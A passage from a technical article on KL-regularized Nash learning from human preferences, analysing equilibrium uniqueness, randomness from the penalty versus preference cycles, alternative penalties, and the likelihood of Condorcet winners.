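τ [KL(π, σ) + KL(σ, π)] = P(π beats π) + P(σ beats σ) − P(π beats σ) − P(σ beats π)

The first two probabilities on the right are each one half, and the last two add up to one, so the right side is zero. Both divergences are therefore zero, and the policies are identical. This holds for every τ above zero, whether or not the preferences contain cycles.

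The cancellation requires both sides of the game to face the same preferences. Vojnović studies networks of agents that each have their own preference data and compare their responses with those of the agents they observe. He proves that when every agent keeps its own fixed reference, the outcome is unique only under certain conditions, for example if every agent's penalty strength is above one half.

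Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, prove that the equilibrium is also unique when a model exchanges several messages with a user before anyone compares the results. The KL divergence over a conversation is the expected sum of the divergences at each turn. The same framework covers a single response written token by token.

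Paraphrases can give the unpenalized game many equilibria. If people are indifferent between two phrasings, and each does equally well against every other response, the two have the same win rate, and the fixed-point equation keeps their relative odds the same as in the reference policy. If the reference policy writes "I would go to Rome" three times as often as "Rome would be my choice", the equilibrium policy does too, at every penalty strength.

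### Why every response keeps some probability

The fixed-point equation multiplies each reference probability μ(y) by an exponential, which is always positive. So π_τ(y) is positive whenever μ(y) is, and zero whenever μ(y) is zero. The regularized equilibrium therefore has the same support as the reference, and if that support contains two or more responses, the policy is random.

Wu and colleagues draw this conclusion for the preference game, as Xiong and colleagues did for reward-based training. In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024), Ye, Xiong and colleagues had already listed the randomness among the reasons for using the penalty. Both groups restrict the game to policies with the same support as the reference. This does not change the equilibrium, because a best reply never leaves out a response that the reference allows.

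The equilibrium is random because of the shape of the KL divergence near zero probability. Suppose that 60 percent of people prefer Rome to Naples, the reference model gives each city equal probability, τ is 0.1, and a player always answers Rome. If the player moves a probability of 0.001 to Naples, the average win rate falls by 0.0001, but the penalty falls by about 0.0008, eight times as much. As the amount moved gets smaller, the reduction in the penalty per unit of probability grows without limit, while the loss in win rate per unit stays the same. Moving a small enough amount therefore always improves the player's result, however strongly people prefer Rome and however weak the penalty.

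This holds for bad responses as well. The penalized equilibrium can produce responses outside the Smith set, which the unpenalized equilibrium never does. Suppose that the reference produces gibberish once in 1,000 answers and otherwise recommends Rome or Naples equally often, and that people are evenly split between the cities but always prefer either one to gibberish. At τ = 0.1, the equilibrium policy still produces gibberish about once in 148,000 answers. Whether such randomness is worth having depends on what the reference contains.

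### How far the equilibrium can move from the reference

Dividing the fixed-point equation for one response by the equation for another and taking logarithms gives

log(π_τ(y)/π_τ(y')) = log(μ(y)/μ(y')) + [P(y beats π_τ) − P(y' beats π_τ)]/τ

The left side is the log-odds between the two responses at the equilibrium, and the first term on the right is their log-odds under the reference. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, write the equilibrium equivalently as the win rates divided by the penalty strength, plus the reference's scores. They describe it as the fixed point that every Nash learning algorithm is meant to reach.

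Because win rates lie between zero and one, training can change the log-odds between two responses by at most 1/τ. The odds can therefore change by a factor of at most about 2.72 at τ = 1, 22,000 at τ = 0.1, and 10⁴³ at τ = 0.01.

Wu and colleagues prove a similar bound for single responses, whose probabilities can rise or fall by a factor of at most exp(1/τ). They use it to show that a learning algorithm does not need to explore deliberately. Algorithms that learn by trial and error usually have to try options they are unsure about, because if a policy drops a good option, the algorithm may never learn that it was good. Under the KL penalty, no candidate policy drops any option, so the algorithm can simply follow its current estimate of the preferences, and its total shortfall grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. However, the guarantee contains the factor exp(1/τ), which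 makes it very loose when the penalty is weak. Wu and colleagues leave open whether that factor is necessary.

A bound on the total divergence follows from the equilibrium's guarantee of at least one half against any opponent. Let the opponent use the reference policy itself, which has no divergence and so pays no penalty. Then

P(π_τ beats μ) − τ KL(π_τ, μ) ≥ ½

No win rate can exceed one, so KL(π_τ, μ) is at most 1/(2τ). The bound is tighter if the win rate over the reference is known. For example, if π_τ beats the reference 70 percent of the time at τ = 0.1, the divergence is at most (0.7 − 0.5)/0.1 = 2. The inequality also implies that the equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons with the reference, and more than half unless the two are identical.

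For a sense of scale, Ye and colleagues measured an average divergence of 456.4 between two versions of Google's Gemma model, one with about 2 billion parameters and one with about 7 billion, on 15,000 prompts. A regularized equilibrium could be that far from its reference only if τ were below about 0.0011. (Divergences between language models can be large because they add up over all the tokens of a response.)

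### The case of two responses

With only two responses, the equation has an explicit solution. Let p be the probability that a person prefers the first response. Against an opponent who gives the first response with probability q, the two win rates are

- first response: q/2 + (1 − q) p
- second response: q (1 − p) + (1 − q)/2

The difference between them is p − ½, whatever q is. The odds at the equilibrium are therefore

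π_τ(1)/π_τ(2) = (μ(1)/μ(2)) exp((p − ½)/τ)

The table shows the result when 70 percent of people prefer the first response and the reference is even.

| Penalty strength τ | Probability of the favorite | How often the other response appears |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.550 | 1 in 2.2 |
| **0.1** | 0.881 | 1 in 8.4 |
| **0.05** | 0.982 | 1 in 56 |
| **0.01** | almost 1 | 1 in 485 million |
| **No penalty** | 1 | never |

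In every row, 70 percent of people prefer the favorite, but its probability ranges from 55 to 100 percent depending on a setting the developer chooses. None of these probabilities therefore measures public opinion.

The equilibrium depends on the reference as much as on the penalty strength. If everyone prefers the first response but the reference gives it only once in 1,000 answers, the equilibrium at τ = 0.1 gives it about 13 percent of the time, compared with every time without the penalty.

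The same penalty strength leaves more randomness in the preference game than in reward-based training. When 60 percent of people prefer Rome and the reference is even, a reward maximizer at τ = 0.1 recommends Rome about 98 percent of the time, but the regularized equilibrium recommends it only 73 percent of the time. The results differ because reward maximization uses Rome's lead in score, which is 0.405, while the preference game uses its margin over one half, which is only 0.1. The gap between lead and margin widens for larger leads, because a margin can never exceed one half. In an example of Vojnović's, one agent's reward for its favorite is 6 points higher than for the alternative, which corresponds to a preference probability of 0.998. With an even reference and τ = 1, the favorite would get 99.8 percent of the probability under reward maximization and 62 percent in the preference game.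 Penalty strengths from the two kinds of training are therefore not directly comparable.

### When the opponent makes no difference

In the two-response case, the opponent's policy dropped out of the formula. The same happens with any number of responses if every margin is a difference between two scores, so that

P(y beats y') = ½ + f(y) − f(y')

for some function f. (The highest and lowest scores can then differ by at most one half.) The win rate of y against an opponent is ½ + f(y) minus the opponent's average score. That average is the same for every y, so it disappears when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one. This leaves

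π_τ(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(f(y)/τ)

This is the policy that reward-based training would produce with f as the reward. It is the best reply to every opponent, so announcing it or learning the opponent's policy in advance would change nothing.

Suppose that 60 percent of people prefer Rome to Naples, 60 percent prefer Naples to Venice, and 70 percent prefer Rome to Venice. Scores of 0.1 for Rome, 0 for Naples and −0.1 for Venice reproduce these preferences. With a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, the equilibrium policy recommends Rome 67 percent of the time, Naples 24 percent and Venice 9 percent. All of this variety comes from the penalty, because Rome is the Condorcet winner and the unpenalized equilibrium always recommends it. Someone who saw only the answers might instead attribute the variety to a game in which each player has to be unpredictable.

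Xiong and colleagues illustrate the reward-based version of this formula with a reference distribution that forms several clusters in a plane and a reward that increases to the right. With a strong penalty, the optimal policy keeps the clusters but shifts weight toward those on the right. As the penalty weakens, the policy follows the reward more closely and the original structure fades. The regularized equilibrium behaves the same way whenever margins are score differences, because the formula is then the same.

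The Bradley–Terry model does not quite fit this case under the ordinary payoff, because it passes the score difference through a logistic curve, but it does fit under the log-odds payoff. Ye and colleagues show that the penalized game then separates into two independent problems, one for each player, of maximizing a reward with a KL penalty. With the ordinary payoff the separation is approximate. Near equal scores, the logistic curve is almost a straight line with a slope of one quarter, so the game at strength τ gives roughly the policy that reward-based training gives at 4τ. In the example with Rome's 60 percent, both policies give Rome a probability of about 73 percent. When scores are far apart, the curve flattens and a player's best reply depends somewhat on the opponent. Even then, neither player needs to be unpredictable, because the highest-scoring response is still the strongest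 against every opponent.

### How much randomness the result guarantees

The KL penalty guarantees only that the policy is not deterministic. If people prefer one of two responses with probability 0.7 and the reference policy gives both equal probability, a penalty strength τ just below 0.01 makes the other response appear once in a billion answers. The policy still has full support, but no user would ever notice. How random the policy is in practice depends on the size of the preference margins relative to τ. With two responses and an equal reference, the favorite reaches 99 percent once its margin over 0.5 is about 4.6 times τ.

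The number of alternatives also matters, and for language models it can be enormous. Suppose that 70 percent of people prefer one response to each of 999 others, that the others all tie, and that the reference gives every response the same probability. At τ = 0.05, the favorite would get 98 percent of the probability if there were only one alternative, but it gets only about 5 percent with all 999. The others share the rest, though each is much less likely than the favorite. A weak penalty can therefore leave much variety if the reference spreads its probability over many responses.

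If the reference model always gives the same response, so does the equilibrium. The equilibrium can therefore be random only if the reference gives at least two responses a nonzero probability. Wu and colleagues assume that it does, and Ye and colleagues add the condition that the initial model is "suitable". Language models meet the first condition almost automatically, since they compute token probabilities with a softmax, which never returns exactly zero. But if the reference puts nearly all its probability on one response, the equilibrium may do so too.

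The result also assumes that the reference stays fixed. If a developer replaces the reference with the newly trained policy after each round, each round shifts the policy further toward the favorite. With two responses, an even starting point, p = 0.7 and τ = 1, one round raises the favorite's probability to 55 percent. After 20 rounds it reaches 98 percent, the same as after a single round at τ = 0.05, and it approaches 100 percent as the rounds continue. Vojnović finds a similar contrast in an example with three agents. Their policies stay spread over several responses when the agents keep their own references, but all three concentrate on one response when each agent's reference is instead an average of the agents' current policies.

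### Other penalties

Uniqueness and randomness have different causes. Suppose we replace the KL penalty with a quadratic one, τ/2 times the sum of (π(y) − μ(y))² over all responses, where π is the policy and μ is the reference. This penalty is also strictly convex, so the earlier argument about interchangeable equilibria still proves that there is exactly one equilibrium, but that equilibrium can be deterministic.

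Take two responses with an even reference. If x is the probability of the favorite, the penalty equals τ (x − ½)², and the best choice is

x = ½ + (p − ½)/(2τ)

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With p = 0.7 and τ = 0.1, the formula gives 1.5, so the equilibrium policy always gives the favorite. If a player who always gives the favorite moves a small probability ε to the other response, the win rate falls by 0.2ε and the penalty falls by only 0.1ε. Under the KL penalty, the saving per unit would be unlimited for small enough ε, but here it has a ceiling. The quadratic penalty leaves the equilibrium random only if τ is larger than the margin.

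Some developers train with penalties other than KL(π, μ). *RSPO* (2025), a method for self-play training, also implements the forward KL divergence, KL(μ, π), and the chi-square divergence, which depends on the average of π(y)/μ(y) over the policy's own responses. The forward divergence is infinite if the policy assigns zero probability to any response the reference can give, so it also guarantees full support. The chi-square divergence behaves more like the quadratic penalty. The table below compares three penalties for p = 0.7 and an even reference.

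| Penalty strength τ | Favorite under KL(π, μ) | Favorite under the quadratic penalty | Favorite under chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.550 | 0.600 | 0.525 |
| **0.1** | 0.881 | 1 | 0.750 |
| **0.05** | 0.982 | 1 | 1 |

The penalties measure distance on different scales, so a given τ does not have the same strength in each column. More importantly, the last two columns reach exactly 1 at a positive τ, but the KL column never does.

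*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) notes that penalties based on Tsallis entropy, including a quadratic one, can encourage sparse policies, which give many responses zero probability. It also shows that learning can be fast under any strongly convex penalty, given certain assumptions about the preferences and the range of available responses. Fast learning therefore does not require the bounded probabilities that Wu and colleagues relied on. Many penalties provide a stable, unique target, but keeping every response possible requires a penalty that becomes infinitely steep as a probability approaches zero.

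### Earlier forms of the idea

Game theorists studied this kind of equilibrium long before Nash learning. In 1995, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced the quantal response equilibrium to describe people who play games imperfectly. In its best-known form, the probability of an action falls exponentially with how much worse it is than the best one, given that everyone else chooses in the same noisy way. This form is the fixed-point equation with a uniform reference. Horwitz and colleagues use the same name for the regularized equilibrium with any reference that gives every response positive probability.

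Players in an ordinary mixed equilibrium randomize to avoid being exploited, but players in a quantal response equilibrium randomize because their choices are noisy, even when one action is best against every opponent.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, replaced the uniform reference with a policy that imitates people. They wanted programs that play well and recognizably like people, and tested them on games including Diplomacy, a seven-player board game in which everyone moves at once. Their algorithm maximizes a player's expected score minus the KL divergence from the imitation policy multiplied by a penalty strength. They prove that, in the long run, this divergence is at most the largest possible reward divided by the penalty strength. For the preference game, that bound would be 1/τ, and the game's symmetry halves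 it to 1/(2τ).

At a penalty strength of 0.1, the program predicted human moves about as accurately as the imitation policy did, and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of that policy. At 0.001, it scored about 5 percent higher than search without a penalty and was about 6 percent better at predicting human moves.

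## Telling the two sources apart

The most direct way to find the source of a model's randomness is to reduce the KL penalty's weight, τ. As τ approaches zero, randomness that only the penalty supports disappears, while mixing that the preference game requires remains. A short proof makes this precise and also covers games that allow randomness without requiring it.

### What the policy approaches as the penalty vanishes

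Let π\* be any unpenalized equilibrium policy. The regularized equilibrium earns at least one half against every opponent, including π\*, so

P(π_τ beats π\*) − τ KL(π_τ, μ) + τ KL(π\*, μ) ≥ ½

Munos and colleagues use the same inequality, with a different opponent, to prove that their algorithm converges. Without a penalty, π\* wins at least half of its comparisons against anyone, so P(π_τ beats π\*) is at most one half. The inequality can then hold only if

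KL(π_τ, μ) ≤ KL(π\*, μ)

The regularized equilibrium is therefore never farther from the reference than any unpenalized equilibrium, whatever the penalty strength.

To find the limit, suppose that the number of responses is finite and that the reference gives each of them a positive probability. Against an arbitrary policy π, the guarantee of one half implies

P(π_τ beats π) ≥ ½ − τ KL(π, μ)

As τ goes to zero, so does the last term. Any policy that π_τ approaches must therefore win at least half of its comparisons against every opponent, which makes it an unpenalized equilibrium policy. It must also satisfy the distance bound, so no unpenalized equilibrium is nearer to the reference. There is only one such nearest policy: if two were equally near, the policy halfway between them would also be an equilibrium, and it would be nearer still because the divergence is strictly convex. So π_τ converges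 to the unpenalized equilibrium nearest the reference. (If the reference can't produce some responses, the same argument applies to the game without them.)

Similar results exist for other penalties. *Learning Nash Equilibria in Monotone Games* (2019) uses a quadratic penalty, and the penalized solution approaches the smallest-norm solution as the penalty vanishes. In coordination games, where players gain by matching one another's choices, *Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization* (2026) shows that the choice of penalty function can determine which equilibrium the penalized solution ends up near.

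### Tied winners

The word "nearest" matters only when the game has several equilibria, as it does when responses tie. Suppose that two phrasings of a recommendation for Rome tie and both beat Naples. Any mixture of the two phrasings is then an equilibrium, and the one nearest the reference keeps them in the reference's proportions. If the reference gives the two phrasings probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 and gives Naples 0.2, the limit gives the phrasings 0.75 and 0.25 and gives Naples 0.

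This is true even if one phrasing beats Naples by a wider margin than the other does. At a positive τ, the wider margin gives that phrasing more than its share, but the advantage depends on how often the opponent recommends Naples. As the penalty weakens, the probability of recommending Naples falls fast enough that the advantage disappears too.

With a quadratic penalty, the limit would instead be 0.7 and 0.3, because that penalty preserves the difference between the two probabilities rather than their ratio. People's preferences are the same in both cases, so the split reflects the reference and the developer's choice of penalty.

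Some randomness can therefore remain as the penalty approaches zero, even though the game doesn't require it. Weakening the penalty rules out randomness that depends on the penalty's strength, but it doesn't distinguish a tie from a cycle.

### Two worked games

The two games below each have three responses and use the same reference (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). We calculated all the figures ourselves from the fixed-point equation.

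- **Game A** is a cycle. Response 1 beats response 2, response 2 beats response 3, and response 3 beats response 1, each with probability 2/3.
- **Game B** is transitive. The responses have scores of 0, 0.2 and 0.1, and each margin is the difference between two scores. So 70 percent of people prefer response 2 to response 1, 60 percent prefer response 2 to response 3, and 60 percent prefer response 3 to response 1.

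| Penalty strength τ | Policy in Game A | Entropy in A | Policy in Game B | Entropy in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reference only** | (0.800, 0.100, 0.100) | 0.639 | (0.800, 0.100, 0.100) | 0.639 |
| **1** | (0.798, 0.089, 0.113) | 0.642 | (0.775, 0.118, 0.107) | 0.689 |
| **0.1** | (0.633, 0.067, 0.300) | 0.832 | (0.442, 0.408, 0.150) | 1.011 |
| **0.05** | (0.449, 0.132, 0.419) | 0.992 | (0.114, 0.780, 0.106) | 0.679 |
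| **0.01** | (0.338, 0.290, 0.372) | 1.093 | (0.000, 1.000, 0.000) | under 0.001 |
| **Limit** | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1.099 | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |

Entropy separates the two games only in the limit as τ goes to 0, because it first rises in both as τ falls. At τ = 0.1 it is higher in the transitive game, Game B, than in the cycle, so someone who stopped there might conclude that Game B is the one that requires mixing. In Game B the reference mostly gives response 1, the worst of the three, and the policy has to pass through mixtures as it shifts to response 2. Its entropy peaks at about 1.012, near τ = 0.096, and then collapses.

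In Game A the penalty makes the policy less random, because the reference is more concentrated than the equilibrium. Every policy in the table has lower entropy than the unpenalized equilibrium. The effects of the two sources on entropy are therefore not additive, and in general we can't attribute one percentage of a policy's entropy to the game and the rest to the penalty.

The games also approach their limits at different rates as τ goes to zero. In Game A, the distance from equal thirds shrinks roughly in proportion to τ, and at τ = 0.001 the policy is about (0.333, 0.329, 0.337). In Game B, the probabilities of the losing responses shrink exponentially. At τ = 0.01, response 3 appears about once in 22,000 answers and response 1 about once in 61 million.

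### How weak the penalty has to be

The effect of τ depends on its size relative to the margins. If every margin in Game A were a hundred times smaller, so that only 50.17 percent of people preferred each winner, the policy at τ = 0.01 would match the table's row for τ = 1. It would be almost identical to the reference, although the unpenalized equilibrium would still be equal thirds. Liu and colleagues justify studying the limit by noting that developers typically use a small τ, but when preferences are close, a value that looks small may still be far from the limit.

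A developer can check how near the limit is by looking for a response that beats the policy. In *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) measure a policy's shortfall by how well its strongest opponent does against it, with both players' penalties included. Every regularized equilibrium has a shortfall of zero by that measure, so the developer's check has to leave the penalties out. In Game A, response 3 beats the policy 59.4 percent of the time at τ = 0.1 and 50.8 percent at τ = 0.01. In Game B, response 2 beats the policy 60.3 percent at τ = 0.1 and almost exactly half the time at τ = 0.01.

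The inequality from the proof also limits how badly the policy can lose. A policy that always gives response y has a divergence of log(1/μ(y)), so

P(y beats π_τ) ≤ ½ + τ log(1/μ(y))

For a response with a reference probability of 0.1, the bound at τ = 0.01 is 52.3 percent. Language models give individual texts much smaller probabilities. A response of 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −1 per token has log(1/μ(y)) = 100, so the bound guarantees a win rate of at most 51 percent only if τ is 0.0001 or smaller. The true win rate may be much lower than the bound, but a τ small enough for three responses may not be small enough for whole texts.

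Developers who can't train with such a weak penalty can instead keep τ fixed and move the reference. *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024) solves the penalized game, makes the solution the new reference, and repeats. The paper tests this method on a cycle in which 90 percent of people prefer b to a, 90 percent prefer c to b, and 80 percent prefer a to c. The unpenalized equilibrium is (4/11, 3/11, 4/11). In the experiment, COMAL reached this equilibrium, while a method with a fixed reference settled at a different policy. The table shows our calculation of the first few rounds, using the paper's preferences and starting point with τ = 0.1.

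| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting reference** | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.300 |
| **After one round** | 0.275 | 0.280 | 0.445 |
| **After two rounds** | 0.359 | 0.239 | 0.402 |
| **After three rounds** | 0.380 | 0.258 | 0.362 |
| **After four rounds** | 0.370 | 0.274 | 0.356 |
| **Unpenalized equilibrium** | 0.364 | 0.273 | 0.364 |

A policy trained with a fixed reference would stop at the second row and give c 45 percent of the time. Moving the reference removes that distortion without lowering τ. When there are only two responses, the same procedure drives a policy toward the favorite, so it separates the mixing that the equilibrium requires from the randomness that the penalty adds, just as lowering τ does.

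A third option is to train with no penalty. In *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, Chen, Zhou and Du (2025) call the error from regularization an unavoidable bias and prove that one unregularized algorithm reaches the unpenalized equilibrium. Their guarantee requires an equilibrium that gives every response positive probability, and the COMAL theorem makes a similar assumption. A game with a Condorcet winner has no such equilibrium. The guarantees therefore don't cover the games in which the test should end with a single response, though the algorithms may still work there.

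### Changing the reference

If the unpenalized equilibrium is unique, the limit doesn't depend on the reference, as long as the reference can produce every response. If the limit comes from a tie, the tied responses keep their relative probabilities from the reference. Suppose a developer changes the reference from (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). In Game A, the limit is still equal thirds. If responses 1 and 2 tied and both beat response 3, the limit would change from (8/9, 1/9, 0) to (1/9, 8/9, 0).

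*NashPG* (2025), a method for finding equilibria in two-player games, treats the penalized solution as a function of the reference. This view is useful for the test because the function can be informative before τ is close to zero. In Game B, the opponent has no effect on the odds between two responses, so any change in the reference's odds changes the regularized equilibrium's odds by the same factor at every τ. Swapping the references divides the odds of response 1 against response 2 by 64 in both the reference and the equilibrium.

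In a cycle, the opponent's policy also changes, which alters the win rates. The table gives the factor by which the same swap reduces the odds of response 1 against response 2.

| Penalty strength τ | Game A | Game B |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 63 | 64 |
| **0.1** | 20 | 64 |
| **0.01** | 1.06 | 64 |

At τ = 0.1, where entropy alone would mislead, the two games respond differently. The test is less clear when the differences are small. In a Bradley–Terry game with the ordinary payoff, win-rate gaps depend somewhat on the opponent, so the odds can differ from the full change even though the preferences contain no cycle. The evidence for required mixing is strong only if the policy stays random while becoming almost insensitive to the reference.

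### Looking for a Condorcet winner

The third test needs no training. A developer who knows the preference probabilities can check whether one response beats all the others. If one does, any randomness in the regularized equilibrium comes from the penalty, whatever the value of τ. If none does and no responses tie, the equilibrium is mixed even without the penalty.

Searching a list of n responses for a Condorcet winner takes fewer than 2n pairwise comparisons. The developer compares two responses, keeps the winner, compares it with the next response, and continues to the end of the list. Only the response left at the end can be a Condorcet winner, because every other response has lost at least once. The developer then makes any remaining comparisons between that response and the others.

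Each comparison may require many human judgments. If 51 percent of a sample prefers one response, the sample needs about 9,600 judgments before a 95 percent confidence interval excludes a tie. A learned preference model gives an estimate immediately, but its errors can create or remove a Condorcet winner. To explain a particular model's behavior, the developer should check the preferences used in its training, even if they differ from the public's.

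The list itself is a more serious limitation. A response that beats twenty sampled answers may lose to one that nobody sampled, and an unsampled response may beat every answer in a cycle among the twenty. The test is therefore conclusive for a fixed list but gives only provisional evidence about all the texts a language model could write.

The lack of a Condorcet winner doesn't explain the randomness of a policy trained with a strong KL penalty. Game A has no Condorcet winner, but at τ = 1 its policy is nearly a copy of the reference, and would have been more concentrated if the reference had been. Testing for a Condorcet winner shows whether the game requires mixing, but we have to vary τ and μ to see whether that requirement has much effect on the policy.

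### Why one policy is not enough

The clearest case is a symmetric cycle of three responses with a uniform reference policy. Giving each response probability one third is then both the reference policy and an unpenalized equilibrium. The regularized equilibrium can be no farther from the reference than this equilibrium, whose distance is zero, so it is also uniform at every τ. *Large Scale Learning of Agent Rationality in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2019) gives the usual description of such noisy play, which is uniform when the noise is strong and approaches a Nash equilibrium as the noise vanishes, but in this game both limits are the same policy.

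Weakening the penalty can't tell the two sources apart in this case, because a population that is indifferent among all three responses would also produce equal thirds at every τ. Changing the reference can, because the indifferent population's policy matches the new reference exactly, while the policy in the cycle returns to equal thirds as τ falls.

Knowing τ and μ isn't enough to identify the source from a single policy, even when the reference is uneven. The fixed-point equation can be rearranged as

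P(y beats π_τ) = τ log(π_τ(y)/μ(y)) + a constant

The policy therefore determines each response's win rate against the policy, up to a shared constant, but not the separate preference probabilities averaged in that win rate. If the win rates differ by no more than one half, we can use them as scores to build a transitive game with the same regularized equilibrium.

For Game A at τ = 0.1, those scores are about −0.023, −0.040 and 0.110. In the resulting transitive game, 63.3 percent of people prefer response 3 to response 1, 65.0 percent prefer response 3 to response 2, and 51.7 percent prefer response 1 to response 2. With the same reference and penalty, the transitive game also has the policy (0.633, 0.067, 0.300), so no number of samples could distinguish the two models. At τ = 0.01, however, the transitive game's model gives response 3 more than 99.99 percent of the time, while Game A's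 model gives it 37 percent.

If τ is unknown, even less can be recovered. Halving both τ and every margin leaves the policy unchanged, so strong preferences with a strong penalty can produce the same policy as weak preferences with a weak one. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) addresses a related problem, inferring both the payoffs and the players' degree of rationality from their behavior in games with an entropy bonus.

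### The three-type example with a penalty

These tests are relevant to the best-known argument that the equilibrium preserves variety. In their three-type example, Munos and colleagues contrast a nearly even equilibrium with a reward maximizer that always gives one response, but neither method includes a KL penalty. Since reward-based training usually includes one, we repeat the comparison with a penalty in both methods. The results below are again our own calculations.

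The first step is to find the reward. Munos and colleagues prove that the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores reproduce each response's average win rate over the distribution used to sample the comparisons. If developers sample the three responses uniformly, the average margins of y1, y2 and y3 are ε/4, −ε/4 and 0, counting each response's tie with itself. When two scores are close, the margin is about a quarter of their difference, so for small ε the fitted scores are about (ε, −ε, 0).

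With an even reference and a penalty of 0.1, the reward-trained policy at ε = 0.01 is about (0.367, 0.301, 0.332). Its entropy is 1.095, compared with 1.098 for the unpenalized equilibrium. The penalty also removes the reward maximizer's jump from y2 to y1 at ε = 0. At ε = −0.01, the probabilities of y1 and y2 are swapped, and the policy changes smoothly between ε = −0.01 and ε = 0.01.

The penalty alone thus removes much of the contrast in this case, though the reward-trained policy is still more sensitive to the population. Near ε = 0, the probability of y1 rises by about 3.3 times the change in ε, compared with 0.5 times for the unpenalized equilibrium. The contrast returns when ε is large relative to the penalty:

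| ε | Penalty strength | Reward-trained policy | Regularized equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.01** | 0.1 | (0.367, 0.301, 0.332) | (0.340, 0.331, 0.329) |
| **0.01** | 0.01 | (0.665, 0.090, 0.245) | (0.339, 0.337, 0.323) |
| **0.01** | 0.001 | (1.000, 0.000, 0.000) | (0.338, 0.338, 0.323) |
| **0.2** | 0.1 | (0.869, 0.015, 0.115) | (0.477, 0.290, 0.233) |

The first three rows apply the main test. As the penalty weakens, the reward-trained policy collapses to one response and the game's policy barely changes. The last row shows that a less balanced population brings back much of the difference even at the original penalty strength. (A given strength is effectively weaker in reward-based training than in the game, but no choice of strength would keep the reward-trained policy mixed in the limit.)

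The near-even result also depends on uniform comparisons, which developers seldom have. Suppose ε = 0, so the three types are equally common, but the comparisons come from a reference of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Most comparisons then involve y1, which beats y3 but loses to y2, so the fitted scores are about (0, 0.48, −0.48). With the same reference and a penalty of 0.1, the reward-trained policy gives y2 about 94 percent of the time, although the population favors no response over the others. The regularized equilibrium at the same strength is (0.633, 0.300, 0.067). It leans toward the reference, but the sampling of comparisons doesn't create a false favorite, because an accurate preference model keeps the three pairwise probabilities separate.

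## How often preferences call for a mixed equilibrium

Without ties, the unpenalized equilibrium is mixed exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. The strongest argument that this is the normal case for language models comes from Liu and colleagues, who prove that the chance of a Condorcet winner approaches zero as a fixed group of people ranks more and more responses.

### A few labelers and many responses

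Liu and colleagues assume that each labeler (a person who compares responses for the developer) has a strict ranking of all n responses, and that these rankings are independent random draws. In the simplest version, which voting theorists call impartial culture, every ranking is equally likely. The more general Luce model gives each response i a positive weight λᵢ. A labeler picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then picks a second from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. Impartial culture is the special case in which all the weights are equal.

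Suppose there are m labelers, at least three, and the weights stay between two fixed positive limits. The probability that a Condorcet winner exists then shrinks at the rate

n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉)

apart from logarithmic factors, where ⌈m/2⌉ is m/2 rounded up. With three labelers the rate is n^(−1/2), so the probability falls tenfold when the number of responses grows a hundredfold. With five labelers it is n^(−2/3), and with any even number it is 1/n.

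A rough calculation for three labelers shows where the rate comes from. Suppose a response is in the top fraction u of all three lists. A given rival ranks above it on two particular lists with probability about u², so a majority prefers roughly n u² rivals to it. For there to be no such rival, u must be about n^(−1/2) or smaller. The chance that a given response ranks that high on all three lists is u³, or n^(−3/2). Any of the n responses could be the winner, so the probability that there is one is about n × n^(−3/2) = n^(−1/2). The same argument applies to m labelers, with ⌈m/2⌉ lists in place of two and m in place of three.

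The result holds even when the responses differ in quality. If one response has a much larger weight than all the others, a small group of labelers will still prefer some rival to it, given enough rivals. Liu and colleagues also let some labelers have arbitrary rankings, and the probability still goes to zero as long as more than half the labelers follow the Luce model.

They checked the rate by simulating three to six labelers and 100 to 400 responses. In each setting, they gave one response a weight between 1 and about 1.65 times that of each of the others, and used a million simulated groups to estimate how often it was the Condorcet winner. The estimates closely matched the predicted rate for one particular response, n^(−m/⌈m/2⌉), which does not have the extra factor of n. The simulations are useful because the theorem's explicit upper bound is very loose. By our calculation, for three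 labelers and equal weights, the bound is below one only with more than about 10³⁰ responses.

Liu and colleagues also prove that, under the same assumptions, the probability that the preferences contain a cycle somewhere approaches one exponentially fast as n grows. Having no Condorcet winner is a stronger condition, because it requires a cycle at the top, and its probability approaches one much more slowly.

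### Many labelers and a fixed set of responses

The theorem keeps the number of labelers fixed while the number of responses grows. For the Luce model, the conclusion reverses if the set of responses is fixed and the number of labelers grows instead. A single labeler prefers response i to response j with probability λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with log λ as the score. As the number of labelers grows, the share who prefer i to j converges to this probability, so population preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model. If all the weights differ, the response with the largest weight is then the Condorcet winner, and the unpenalized equilibrium always gives it.

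The favorite in the simulations shows how many labelers this takes. At a weight of 1.65, a labeler prefers it to any given rival with probability 0.62. With only three labelers, a given rival beats it 32 percent of the time, and it is very unlikely to beat all of its rivals when there are hundreds. With m labelers, the chance that it fails to beat a given rival is at most exp(−0.03m), by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error. Adding up this bound over all the rivals gives the following numbers.

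| Number of responses | Labelers that guarantee the favorite a 99% chance of being the Condorcet winner |
|---|---|
| **400** | 354 |
| **1 million** | 615 |
| **10¹⁰⁰** | 7,831 |

The required number of labelers grows only with the logarithm of the number of responses. This does not contradict the theorem, because its upper bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with the number of labelers, m. For 354 labelers and these weights, the factor is about 10³⁶⁷, so the bound is uninformative unless the number of responses exceeds that.

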